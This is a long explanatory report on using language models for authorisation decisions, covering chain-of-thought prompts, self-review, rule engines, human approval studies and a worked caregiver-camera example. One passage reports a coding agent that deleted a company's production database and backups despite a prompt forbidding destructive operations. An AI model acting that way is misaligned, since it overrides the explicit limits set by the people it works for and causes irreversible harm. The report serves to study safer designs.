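# Chain-of-thought prompts for authorisation decisions: structured steps, self-checks and the limits of self-correction

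## What an authorisation decision is and how a language model is asked to make one

Access control is the branch of computer security that deals with who may do what to which data, program or device. In an authorisation decision, a subject asks to perform an action on a resource, and the system allows the request, denies it or escalates it to a person. For decades, ordinary software has made these decisions by comparing each request with rules that programmers wrote as code. Some newer systems give all or part of the job to a large language model, mostly because people write their rules in prose and include conditions that can't be checked against a clock or database. *Say What You Mean* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, LACE, which controls devices in smart homes. Its prompt lists six steps for the model, from verifying the subject's identity to reviewing the finished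 decision and correcting it.

### Requests and policies

Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0*, an industry standard for software that asks for such rulings and returns them, divide a request into four parts. The subject is the person or machine that the request concerns. The action is the type of access, the resource is its target, and the context covers circumstances such as the time of day or the subject's location. In their sample request a user named Alice wants to read account 123 at 01:22 on an October night. The documentation of Cedar, a language for writing policies as code, condenses all this into one question: "Can this principal take this action on this resource in this context?" ("Principal" is another word for subject.)

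The standard also separates the component that decides from the component that enforces. A language model that rules on camera requests only decides, and other software opens or blocks the video stream.

A policy is a written rule, which Cheng and colleagues divide into a subject, a resource, an action, an effect and conditions. In their example, children may watch television only between 18:00 and 20:00 on weekends. The subject is children, the resource is the television, the action is watching, the effect is to allow, and the conditions are the hours and the days. Software can check these conditions against a clock and a calendar, but deciding whether a fuzzy condition such as "in an emergency" holds takes judgement.

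Authorisation differs from authentication, which is meant to establish who is asking. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), in *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*, give the example of a woman who works as a gate guard for one company during the week and as a shift manager for another at weekends. She is the same person on Saturday, but she has no authority to guard the second company's gate. Nor does permission always require authentication. OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet*, a guide for software developers, points out that a visitor who has never logged in may still have permission to see a public page. Under the current definition from NIST, the US standards institute, authentication establishes only that the subject controls the secrets that go with an account, such as a password, and someone who has stolen the password controls it too.

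When no policy covers a request, an application must still either release the data or withhold it, as OWASP observes. The usual answer is to deny by default. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) made this one of its eight design principles, crediting E. Glaser with suggesting it in 1965. Under this principle, the starting position is no access, and the rules identify the cases in which access is permissible. Cedar allows a request if at least one matching policy permits it and no matching policy forbids it, and otherwise denies it. An empty set of policies therefore denies every request, and a single "forbid" overrides any number of "permits". This override is a combining rule, which states what happens when policies disagree. Other combining rules are possible, and policies written in prose often come with none.

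### False allows and false denies

A false allow permits a request that the policies forbid, and a false deny blocks one that they permit. This report uses these terms because researchers use "false positive" and "false negative" in opposite senses. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025), which tests whether language models respect database permissions, counts a false allow as a false positive. Studies of coding agents tend to count the same error as a false negative, because they treat the guard as a detector of forbidden actions.

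Escalations are harder to count. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, class them as not granting access, which seems right because the subject has no access until a person answers. Escalating a request that the policies permit is safer than denying it outright, but the subject still has to wait.

False allows and false denies differ in how soon people notice them. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that mistakes which open an unwanted path go unnoticed in normal use, because people don't normally try paths they aren't supposed to have. A false deny is noticed at once, when the person it blocks complains, so it is easier to fix, but it can still do harm. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, warn that after enough false denials users may switch the guard off or grant broader permissions to get their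 work done. Either response creates the exposure the guard was meant to prevent.

Wrongly granting access and wrongly refusing it also do different amounts of harm, depending on the request. For most business data a leak is worse than a delay, but in medicine a delay can be worse. *ACTION-EHR*, a 2020 paper on a blockchain system for cancer patients' records, describes an unconscious patient who arrives at an institution where no caregiver has the right to open the patient's record and nobody can now update the permissions. Hospitals deal with such cases through "break-glass" access. According to *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* (2026), a clinician overrides the normal controls but has to give a justification, the system logs the event, and someone reviews it afterwards. US health-data rules require an emergency access procedure, according to the University at Buffalo's *Emergency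 Access Procedure Policy (UBIT HIPAA)*.

A little arithmetic shows how much the costs matter. Let *p* be the probability that the policies really permit a request, *A* the cost of a false allow and *D* the cost of a false deny. Allowing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*A*, and denying has an expected cost of *pD*. Allowing is the cheaper choice only when

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *D*).

If a false allow is nine times as bad as a false deny, the system should be more than 90% sure that access is authorised before allowing it. If a false deny is nine times as bad as a false allow, more than 10% is enough. If the prompt doesn't say how bad each error is, the threshold depends on the model's training and varies by model. In *Privacy Conductor* (2026), where language models supplied the labels for a document-access gate, Anthropic's models wrongly granted a role at 2.04 to 4.45 times the rate at which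 they wrongly withheld one. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini erred towards refusal.

A single accuracy figure doesn't show this lean, so each type of error needs its own rate: false allows as a share of the requests that the policies forbid, and false denies as a share of those they permit. Jing and colleagues gave several models 1,215 requests, of which 767 were permitted and 448 forbidden. GPT-OSS Safeguard, an OpenAI model built for policy checks, got 84.2% right. It denied 174 of the permitted requests (23%), and these made up nearly all its errors. Qwen3.5-9B, a small general-purpose model, got 69.4% right and approved 261 of the forbidden requests (58%). For anyone guarding a bedroom camera, this difference in the type of error matters more than the difference in accuracy.

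### How a language model arrives at a decision

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software running the model picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If the model gives "allow" a probability of 70% and "deny" 30% at the point where the decision belongs, ten runs of the same prompt will produce about three denials.

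Developers can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature, *T*. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 0.5 turns 70:30 into roughly 84:16, and as *T* approaches zero, the model becomes certain to pick the most likely token. Even at zero, a hosted model may give different answers to the same request, because tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change which of two almost equally likely tokens it picks. A model that gives the same answer every time can still be wrong. Jing and colleagues ran two models three times each on the same 160 test requests at a temperature of 0.7, and the number of forbidden requests that were allowed changed between runs in several of their set-ups. A rule engine, the ordinary software that evaluates policies written as code, returns the same result for the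 same input every time.

Chain-of-thought prompting means instructing a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google named the technique in 2022, in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put a few worked examples with written-out reasoning into the prompt, and large models became much better at arithmetic word problems and some other reasoning tasks. Whatever the model writes becomes part of the text from which it computes the next token, so a decision that comes after a list of policy checks depends on those checks, including any mistaken ones, as well as on the request.

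Developers train reasoning models to produce long intermediate working without being told to, largely by rewarding correct final answers to problems with checkable solutions. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first widely known example, and the leading models of 2026 work this way. An instruction to think before answering is therefore mostly redundant for these models, but the prompt may still need to specify which checks an authorisation decision must include.

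Many authorisation prompts, including LACE's, end with an instruction to review the decision and fix any errors. What this can achieve depends on the information available to the model. In intrinsic self-correction, the model revises its answer using only the request, the policies and its own earlier text. With external feedback, it also receives information from another source, such as a test result, a person's ruling or a rule engine's verdict. LACE uses both. In the fifth step of its prompt, the model checks whether its decision complies with all the policies, which is intrinsic self-correction. A rule engine called Open Policy Agent then evaluates the same request against coded versions of the policies. If the two results disagree, LACE either discards the model's decision or prompts the model to reconsider. In the second case, the model still revises its own answer, but in response to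 an independent result.

### The running example: a caregiver and a bedroom camera

The following case is invented. A resident's home has one camera in the living room and another in the bedroom. At 02:10 an approved caregiver asks to view the bedroom camera. A fall sensor has fired once, and the resident does not answer the phone. The home has four policies:

- **P1.** Approved caregivers may view the living-room camera from 08:00 to 20:00.
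- **P2.** Only the resident may view the bedroom camera.
- **P3.** In an emergency an approved caregiver may view any camera.
- **P4.** Accounts under review have no access.

The subject is the caregiver, the action is viewing, the resource is the bedroom camera, and the context is the hour, the sensor and the unanswered phone. P1 does not apply because it covers a different room and different hours. P4 depends on a fact that is missing from the request, although some record will contain it.

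P2 and P3 are harder. Cheng and colleagues define an "effect conflict" between two policies, and their definition fits here. Writing *S*, *R*, *A*, *E* and *C* for the subjects, resources, actions, effect and conditions of each policy, P2 and P3 conflict if

(*S*₂ ∩ *S*₃ ≠ ∅) ∧ (*R*₂ ∩ *R*₃ ≠ ∅) ∧ (*A*₂ ∩ *A*₃ ≠ ∅) ∧ (*E*₂ ≠ *E*₃) ∧ SAT(*C*₂ ∧ *C*₃).

In words, the policies cover some of the same people, resources and actions, they have opposite effects, and their conditions can hold at the same time (SAT stands for "satisfiable"). If P2 is read as a ban on everyone except the resident, both policies apply when an approved caregiver tries to view the bedroom camera in an emergency. P2 has no conditions, so it still denies access, while P3 allows it. The home has no combining rule to determine which policy prevails. If a deny always wins, as in Cedar, P3 can never allow access to the bedroom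 camera, which is odd for a policy about "any camera". If P3 wins, the decision depends entirely on what counts as an "emergency".

P2 can also be read as a permission instead of a ban. On that reading, "Only the resident may view" allows the resident to view and leaves everyone else denied only by default, so P3 can permit a caregiver to view without conflict. Prose rules often have this problem. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati took sentences of the form "only X may do Y" from five public sets of policies and turned them into bans. Of the 23 bans that one of the researchers wrote, 16 blocked something that the full set of policies allowed, generally through a different rule. They could check this because each set also existed as formal rules, whereas the household's policy exists only as four sentences.

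It is also unclear whether there is an emergency. A single sensor alert may mean a fall or a false alarm, and an unanswered phone call at 02:10 may mean the person is asleep or lying injured. P3 does not specify how much evidence is enough or who judges it. Weighing the possible harms does not make the decision easy either, because a false allow would let someone else see a sleeping person's bedroom, while a false deny could leave an injured person without help until morning.

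## Deciding which requests need a model and which need fixed rules

Before writing any prompt, a designer has to choose which decisions a language model will make, and choosing none is a serious option.

### The case against giving a model the decision

Windley (2025), in *AI Is Not Your Policy Engine (And That's a Good Thing)*, argued that authorisation is a question of authority rather than language. Software has to decide who may do what in the same way every time, and language models don't reliably do that. A prompt can't guarantee it either, because an instruction such as "do not reveal confidential information" only describes what the developer wants, and the model may not follow it. Windley proposed completing authorisation before building the prompt. A policy engine decides what the user may see, other software filters the data accordingly, and the model receives only the permitted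 data.

The point about enforcement is hard to dispute. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) lists several accidents of this kind. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and all its backups in a single call, although its prompt explicitly prohibited destructive operations. That agent could delete the data itself, whereas a model that only rules on camera requests relies on other software to open the video stream. The model's rulings can still be wrong or change from one run to the next.

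Models have done badly on policies already written as code. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026) asked models to predict the outcome of 20 requests, half allowed and half denied, for each of 587 policies for Amazon's cloud service. The reasoning models were right between 59.1% and 67.9% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. One of them was Grok 3, from early 2025, and current models would probably do better. But a rule engine evaluates such policies exactly and with very little computation, so there is little reason to use a model for them.

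Models seem to be least consistent on unclear cases, which are also the cases that fixed rules handle worst. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a model label software tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. The model gave ten clear-cut tools the same labels in all ten runs, but its action labels for five of ten difficult tools varied between runs. The tools were hand-picked, so these numbers aren't general error rates.

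### What fixed rules leave undecided

A rule engine can apply P3, the household's emergency policy, only if it has a value for "emergency". A programmer could define an emergency as one fall alarm plus one unanswered phone call. That definition gives the same result every time, but it isn't the policy the household wrote. It excludes a kitchen fire and includes a false alarm from a sensor falling off a shelf while the resident sleeps through the phone call. In a milder example from Cheng and colleagues, a rule that applies "when someone is in the living room" may fail to match a report of motion on the living-room camera.

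Alternatively, the programmer could give the engine an input called "emergency" that something else sets to true or false. The engine is then deterministic, but whoever or whatever sets the input still has to judge whether there is an emergency. At 02:10 that has to be a person or a model. So for fuzzy conditions, the useful comparison is between a model and the person who would otherwise decide.

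### How well people decide

The largest comparison comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is a coding agent that runs commands on a developer's computer, and it used to ask the user to approve many of them by default. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, and the testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it.

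The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of them (89%). The check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that the check allowed. Both allowed the remaining 110. Requiring approval from both would therefore have blocked 943 commands, only 6 more than the check blocked by itself.

People also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline known as approval fatigue. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, though this doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are presumably harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code submits for approval, so they do object when the question seems worth their attention. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make these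 decisions, likewise cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% to other settings. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, so they had little to lose. They knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual or more inclined to keep the task moving. Anthropic also sells the product and published the result while making the automated check its default. Because the test used only dangerous commands, it measured false allows but not how many harmless commands the testers or the automated check would have blocked. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that the check is better than constant human approval, but pointed out that it still missed 11%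 of the commands. He also wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

In two smaller studies by other researchers, people did better, though still not well. In Yan's study, 34 people from outside the software industry each approved or denied 18 actions by a simulated assistant, and they blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond their instructions. Some of those actions were fairly innocent, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 approved. Twelve also let the assistant read private messages it didn't need to read.

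In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) varied what the reviewer could see. Their 80 volunteers made 960 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's stated limits. With a short description of the action, people approved 55.0% of the forbidden requests. This fell to 43.3% when they also saw the exact details of the action, and to 32.5% when the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps were added. Adding a single statement of the combined consequence lowered it to 24.2%, although this last improvement was small enough to be chance. Across the four versions, approval of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%, and the typical decision took about twice as long.

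People blocked between 14% and 76% of the bad requests, depending on what they saw, how often they had to answer and how obvious the problem was. A relative who receives one well-explained call a year about a bedroom camera would probably do better than a developer answering a fiftieth prompt, but none of these studies tested anything like that call.

Escalation is also less cautious than it looks. Another group in Yan's study set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and, when asked, approved 133 of the 199 actions that exceeded the assistant's instructions. Every action involving private data in that simulation was unnecessary, so "never" would not have blocked anything useful, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask". A household that writes "ask the family" into its policies has postponed the decision, and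 the family may approve the request quickly.

### Translating the policies into code once

A third option is to have a model translate the written policies into code once, have someone check the code, and then let a rule engine decide each request. Windley supports this use of models in *Policy Authoring and Analysis with AI* (2025), where the model proposes and explains policy changes and a person reviews every line. People can find and correct mistakes before anyone asks for access, but any mistake they miss affects every later request it covers.

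Reported accuracy depends heavily on what the researchers count. LACE's models translated 96% to 99% of policies correctly before any checks, and Cheng and colleagues report 100% after checks. In *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026), Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy reported that 95.3% of their translations compiled, meaning the engine could load them, but they counted only policies their system had accepted for translation. In their later paper, *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), they counted all 372 statements in the test set. For 50.3% of them, the system produced code that passed every automated test, compared with 15.3% for a single prompt to the same model.

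Most of the shortfall came from statements the system produced no code for. The full system attempted 206 of the 372, and about 91% of those passed. On the 77 statements that both methods attempted, the system scored 90.9% and the single prompt 74.0%. An untranslated statement is at least visible, so someone can write the missing rule by hand. Passing the tests is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the system generated them from its own interpretation of each statement. If that interpretation was wrong, the code and the tests could share the mistake.

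The more worrying errors are in code that loads without complaint. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy describe four kinds, and three of them are easy to picture in the caregiver's case:

- **A missing ban.** The model turns "Accounts under review have no access" into a default of no access and writes no active ban. A caregiver under review who satisfies P1 can then still watch the living room.
- **A lost condition.** P3 becomes "an approved caregiver may view any camera", at any time.
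- **A role in place of particular people.** "Approved caregivers" becomes everyone with the role of caregiver, including people this household never approved.

The fourth is code with no default answer, so a request that matches no rule returns "undefined" instead of "deny". The outcome then depends on how the enforcing software handles an undefined result.

Structural checks tend to miss errors of meaning, because a permission can be well formed and still grant the wrong access. In *Text2NGAC*, Habib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) translated policies into a graph of users, resources and permissions, then planted faults to test their checks. The checks found 99.7% of 918 structural faults, such as a missing or reversed link. They found only 11 of 120 errors (9.2%) in which a permission named a broader resource than its source sentence, such as a patient's whole record instead of the patient's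 medical identifier.

In a follow-up published the same month, *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) checked the meaning instead. Their software turns each coded rule back into English, and a model judges whether the original sentence states that rule. This caught 109 of the same 120 errors (90.8%) and wrongly flagged 2.3% of 610 correct permissions. When the new system translated 714 sentences itself, the full set of checks sent 75 to a person, including 26 of the 31 whose translations contained errors. Three of the five faulty translations that the checks missed had lost a condition. The same error in P3 would remove the only limit on when caregivers may watch.

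Wording also affects accuracy. When Habib and colleagues paraphrased a sample of hospital-record policies without changing their meaning, a single model's accuracy fell from 80.6% to 61.1%, even with synonyms counted as correct. Their full system seemed less sensitive to paraphrasing, but the sample was too small to be sure.

Vatsa and colleagues argue that the whole approach is paradoxical, because existing tools can compile a complete and unambiguous specification without a language model, while an ambiguous one has no correct answer to check the translation against. This seems too pessimistic for a household, because its members can say what they meant. Translating P2 forces someone to decide whether it is a ban or a permission, and the family can make that decision calmly in advance.

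The line-by-line review of the translation that Windley recommends is likely to work much better if the reviewer can also see what each line permits. In a user study by Vatsa and colleagues, people reviewing policy changes were right 39% of the time on the hardest task when they read the raw code, and 93% of the time with a readable summary of the requests that the policy allowed.

### The rule engine as a check on the model

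LACE sends simple requests to a rule engine and ambiguous ones to a model, then uses the engine to check the model's decisions. How useful this check is depends on the conditions in the policy.

For P1, software can look up all three facts needed (the account, the camera and the time), so the engine's answer is complete and the model isn't needed. The only benefit of running both is that a disagreement might expose a mistranslated policy, and LACE logs disagreements.

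P3 is different. Let *L* stand for the part that software can look up, namely that the person is an approved caregiver whose account is not under review. Let *F* stand for the fuzzy part, that there is an emergency. Assuming that P3 takes priority over P2, access under P3 requires

*L* ∧ *F*.

If *L* is false, the engine can deny the request whatever the model concluded. If *L* is true, the right decision depends entirely on *F*, which the engine can't evaluate. The programmer has three options, and none of them tests the model's judgement:

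- **Leave *F* out.** The engine then allows access at all times. When Habib, Zhang and Haider exported their policies to an engine that couldn't check conditions, 98 of 715 permissions (13.7%) became broader than the text.
- **Treat *F* as false.** The engine then never grants access under P3. Habib and colleagues recommend this "strict export" for deployment, with the application checking the conditional permissions separately.
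- **Take *F* from the model.** The engine then agrees with the model about the emergency automatically, and the agreement is worthless as evidence.

An engine that runs after the model can therefore block a caregiver whose account is under review, but it can't detect a false emergency. It can also block the caregiver by running first, which saves a call to the model. The model then only needs to determine whether there is an emergency, and the engine combines that result with the facts it has looked up. This limits the damage from a bad model. If the model classified every night as an emergency, approved caregivers could watch any camera at any hour, but strangers and accounts under review would still have no access.

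Other systems also put fixed rules first. Li and colleagues' ConLeash, which controls an AI agent's tool calls, turns limits written in plain language into bans that no later approval can override. It allows calls within boundaries the user has already approved and asks the user about the rest. In 984 test sequences, it let through 98.3% of the harmless calls and caught 99.4% of those that exceeded the user's permission. In 50 real sessions, it caught 278 of 291 such calls (95.5%). Fixed rules can still miss violations because they depend on a correct description of each request and a correct translation of each limit.

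### Sorting the four policies

The designer can sort the policies one condition at a time. If a clock, a database or an account record can settle a condition, it belongs in the rule engine. If a condition takes judgement, it goes to a model, which should answer only that question. If a wrong decision can't be undone and could do serious harm, a person should make the final decision. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a similar order for agents, in which bans apply first, automatic permissions second, and a person decides whatever remains. It also classes actions by reversibility and potential damage. Anthropic is confident in the automated check but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

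| Policy | What software can look up | What needs judgement | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1: living room, 08:00 to 20:00 | Approved caregiver, camera, time | Nothing | Rule engine |
| P2: bedroom, resident only | Resident's account, camera | Nothing, once the household has chosen between a ban and a permission | Rule engine |
| P3: any camera in an emergency | Approved caregiver | Whether there is an emergency | Rule engine, then model; a person as well for the bedroom |
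| P4: no access under review | Account status | Nothing | Rule engine, before anything else |

For the request at 02:10, the engine starts with P4. If the caregiver's account is under review, it denies the request without calling the model. Otherwise it finds that P1 doesn't apply and that P2 and P3 may conflict. The household must already have settled that conflict, because neither the engine nor the model has the authority to choose. Suppose the household has made P3 an exception to P2. The model then receives the sensor alert and the unanswered call, and judges whether they could amount to an emergency. A request with no sign of trouble stops there, so the family gets fewer calls and the risk of approval fatigue is lower.

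This request does show signs of trouble, and nobody can undo a view of someone's bedroom, so it goes to a person. The resident is the obvious choice but isn't answering the phone, so the household needs to name someone else, who should see the alert, the failed call and exactly what the caregiver would be able to watch. The household also needs a rule for when that person doesn't answer either, because if the resident has fallen, waiting has the same effect as denying the request.

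## Writing the decision as steps, and what the steps add

A prompt can give a model the request and the policies and ask only for a decision, or it can also list checks to make before deciding. The prompt in LACE, the smart-home system built by Cheng and colleagues, lists six. These are a sensible starting point for similar prompts, but LACE's own test can't show whether they improve the decisions, and other studies provide only part of the missing evidence.

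### How LACE reaches a decision

LACE first has to find the policies that bear on the request. It stores each policy as an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. When a request arrives, the software writes it out as a sentence, computes its embedding *q*, and compares this with the embedding *p* of every policy using cosine similarity:

score = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| |*p*|).

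The software puts the highest-scoring policies into the prompt. The score measures how closely a policy resembles the request, but a policy can matter without resembling it. P4, "Accounts under review have no access", mentions neither caregivers nor cameras, so the household's other three policies may well outrank it when a caregiver asks to view the bedroom camera. If the software kept only three policies, the model would then decide without P4 in its prompt.

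The prompt casts the model as a security expert, explains the parts of a policy and sets out six steps:

1. Verify the subject's identity.
2. Check each policy.
3. Analyse fuzzy conditions, such as whether the situation is an emergency.
4. Allow or deny the request, and give the rationale.
5. Review whether the decision complies with all the policies, and look for conflicts.
6. Correct any errors and evaluate the decision again.

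The model must answer in JSON, a text format that software can read, and put the "decision" field before the "reason" field. Open Policy Agent, the rule engine, then checks the result.

Two details of this design look like mistakes. Conflicts between policies first come up in step 5, after the model has decided, although in the caregiver's case the conflict between P2 and P3 largely determines the answer. The output format also has no place for steps 1 to 3. If a model returns only the JSON, it writes the decision before any of its checks, and the "reason" comes too late to affect the decision. Cheng and colleagues don't report whether their models wrote out the steps before the JSON.

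### What LACE's test measured

Cheng and colleagues started with 500 policies, 300 from an existing dataset and 200 that language models wrote for smart devices. They built 1,000 requests from these policies and labelled each by hand as "allow" or "deny". Six models decided the requests first with the matching policies supplied, and then with LACE retrieving the policies.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Accuracy with retrieval |
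|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Qwen-plus | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Qwen-turbo | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.57 |

For a given decision, precision is the share of times the model was right to make it, and recall is the share of requests deserving that decision that received it. The paper doesn't state which decision these measures refer to. If it was "allow", about a quarter of DeepSeek-V3's approvals were wrong.

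Retrieval lowered accuracy by only 2 points for DeepSeek-V3, but by 12 for Qwen-plus and 13 for Llama. Even the best embedding models matched policies correctly only 86% of the time.

All six models received the same six steps, but their accuracy ranged from 0.59 to 0.88, so the steps don't guarantee good decisions. Whether the steps help at all is unknown, because Cheng and colleagues never ran the prompt without them, or with only the self-check removed. The "baselines" that LACE outperformed are weaker models in the same pipeline. DeepSeek-V3 might have matched its score of 0.88 with a one-sentence prompt, or done much worse.

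The paper mentions a caregiver seeking emergency access to a home camera as a case where accuracy matters more than speed. It gives no separate results for such requests, so the overall figures could come mostly from easier decisions.

### Access-control tests with and without steps

*Role-Conditioned Refusals* makes the comparison missing from LACE, on a small scale. A model receives a question about a database, along with a list of the tables and columns the user's role may see, and must either write the query or refuse. The prompt tells it to work out briefly which tables and columns the question needs, then compare them with the permissions.

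When the researchers removed this reasoning, GPT-4o-mini's F1 score for refusals fell from 0.832 to 0.743. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* into one number, with 1 as the best possible score:

*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

When one call wrote the query and a second checked it, F1 fell from 0.877 to 0.798. The researchers attribute the losses to borderline queries and lower recall. Lower recall on refusals means the system wrongly allows more requests.

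This is the most direct evidence that steps help with authorisation, but it covers one small model from 2024 and one collection of databases. The permissions were explicit lists, which a rule engine can check perfectly, and no request depended on circumstances such as an emergency. The prompt had no self-review. The result therefore supports working out what a request touches before ruling on it, but it doesn't test LACE's steps 3, 5 or 6.

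*Can a Large Language Model Keep My Secrets?* (Hemken, Koneru and colleagues, 2025), a study of confidential emails, tested models on 300 invented requests for company information. In one, a marketing employee asks for financial details that only finance staff, certain executives and auditors may see. The abstract and conclusion both credit chain-of-thought prompting with good results, but the reported results include no step-by-step condition, so the study does not offer a second comparison. The published test prompt requires a one-word answer, and the instruction to think step by step appears only in the prompt that generated the emails.

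The study did compare prompts with and without examples. When the prompt contained the relevant rule, GPT-4o-mini decided 84% of the requests correctly without examples and 90% with two solved examples. When the prompt contained every rule in the dataset instead, the figures were 78% and 85%.

Twenty-three master's students judged 20 of the requests and were right 79% of the time with the rule and 56% without it. GPT-4o-mini scored 90% on the same 20 requests with the rule, which contradicts the abstract's statement that prompting did not surpass people. But I am cautious about calling the model better than the students, because GPT-4o-mini had helped to generate the test, and Hemken and colleagues warn that this can inflate a model's score.

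### Training the policies into the model

Developers can also fine-tune a model, training it further on example decisions so that it needs less instruction in the prompt. Hemken and colleagues did this with Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and reached 98%.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the best version, which had trained on requests without their rules, still scored 96% when the test prompt contained no rule either. People given no rule did little better than guessing. The model most likely learned to recognise how the generated emails differed. The prompt used to produce forbidden requests, for example, included an instruction to make some senders try to persuade the recipient. Hemken and colleagues suggest instead that training without rules worked better because poor-quality rules misled the version trained with them, but they acknowledge that many of the emails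 follow a similar structure.

Zisad and Hasan (2026), in *LLMAC*, trained another small model, Mistral 7B, on seven policies for a homework system. One policy allows only the author to submit an assignment, and another requires at least two reviews before grading. The training used 1,000 of 10,000 generated records, and the model reached 98.5% accuracy. Conventional access-control methods scored between 14.5% and 58.5%, but only because the versions tested couldn't express many of the conditions. Software had computed the correct answers from the policies, so it could have made every decision without error. Zisad and Hasan didn't test an untrained model with the seven policies in its prompt, which would have shown what the training added.

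Fine-tuning may also fail to carry over to new policies. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, a fine-tuned Mistral 7B scored an F1 of 0.933 on new requests from the collection it had trained on, and 0.663 on a different collection with longer policies. A household with four policies doesn't have a thousand labelled examples to train on. If the household rewrites P3, it can update a prompt in a minute, while a fine-tuned model might need new examples and more training.

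### When step-by-step prompting helps in general

There is little evidence from access control, so some of it has to come from research on other tasks. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. Chain-of-thought prompting raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On other tasks, the average score rose from 56.1 to 56.8.

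Their own tests of 14 models showed the same pattern. Written steps mainly helped models carry out calculations and manipulate symbols, and models did better still when they handed that work to a dedicated solver.

This is rather discouraging for authorisation. Steps should help most with comparing times, roles and lists, which a rule engine already does perfectly, and least with judging whether an unanswered phone call suggests an emergency, for which no such tool exists. But applying written rules to a described situation involves both logic and judgement, and Sprague and colleagues found moderate gains on some tasks of that kind.

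Step-by-step prompts may add less to newer models, many of which reason without being asked. In *ReasonLab*, Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) compared prompting techniques on ten sets of multiple-choice questions. In eight models without built-in reasoning, five step-by-step techniques raised accuracy by between 3.92 and 4.69 points, and the differences among the five were small enough to be chance. In four models with built-in reasoning, no technique changed accuracy by more than 0.51 points, which could also be chance. Switching reasoning on made a larger difference for some models, adding 12.74 points for GPT-5.4 but only 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.

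One of the five techniques told the model to reason as a reliability engineer and did no better than the plain instruction. LACE's "security expert" opening is probably harmless, but this result gives little reason to expect it to help much.

A more constrained prompt can lose its advantage too. In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025), such a prompt had a 4-point advantage on GPT-4o, but on GPT-5 it got 97 of 100 problems right, the same as a plain prompt. A simple step-by-step instruction got 99, though a difference of two problems means very little.

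Written reasoning may still matter despite this. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) point out that most studies compare a step-by-step prompt with one that asks for the answer alone, but models often write out their reasoning anyway. Even when the prompt forbade any working, 29 open models gave long answers about a third of the time, and many long answers contain reasoning.

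Ariel and colleagues therefore added a stricter comparison. They wrote the start of the model's answer and stopped the model after at most 16 tokens, which left no room to write out steps. They ran Qwen4-Max, the most accurate model they tested, with its reasoning mode off. On competition mathematics, step-by-step prompting improved its accuracy by 2.7 points over asking for a short answer and by 16.0 points over forcing one. On a set of logic and language tasks, the gains were 8.0 and 16.2 points.

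A capable model may gain little from an instruction to reason, because it would have reasoned anyway, but still lose a lot if the format stops it from reasoning. The size of that loss depends on the task. Questions that require combining facts from several passages are closer to reading policies than mathematics is, and on these the median gain in the main group of models was only 0.7 points.

Ariel and colleagues also suggest that this explains why earlier results conflict. They say that a 2025 report by Meincke, Mollick and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting helps models without built-in reasoning, especially older or smaller ones, and does almost nothing for reasoning models. That report measured the gains against a baseline in which models were free to reason before answering.

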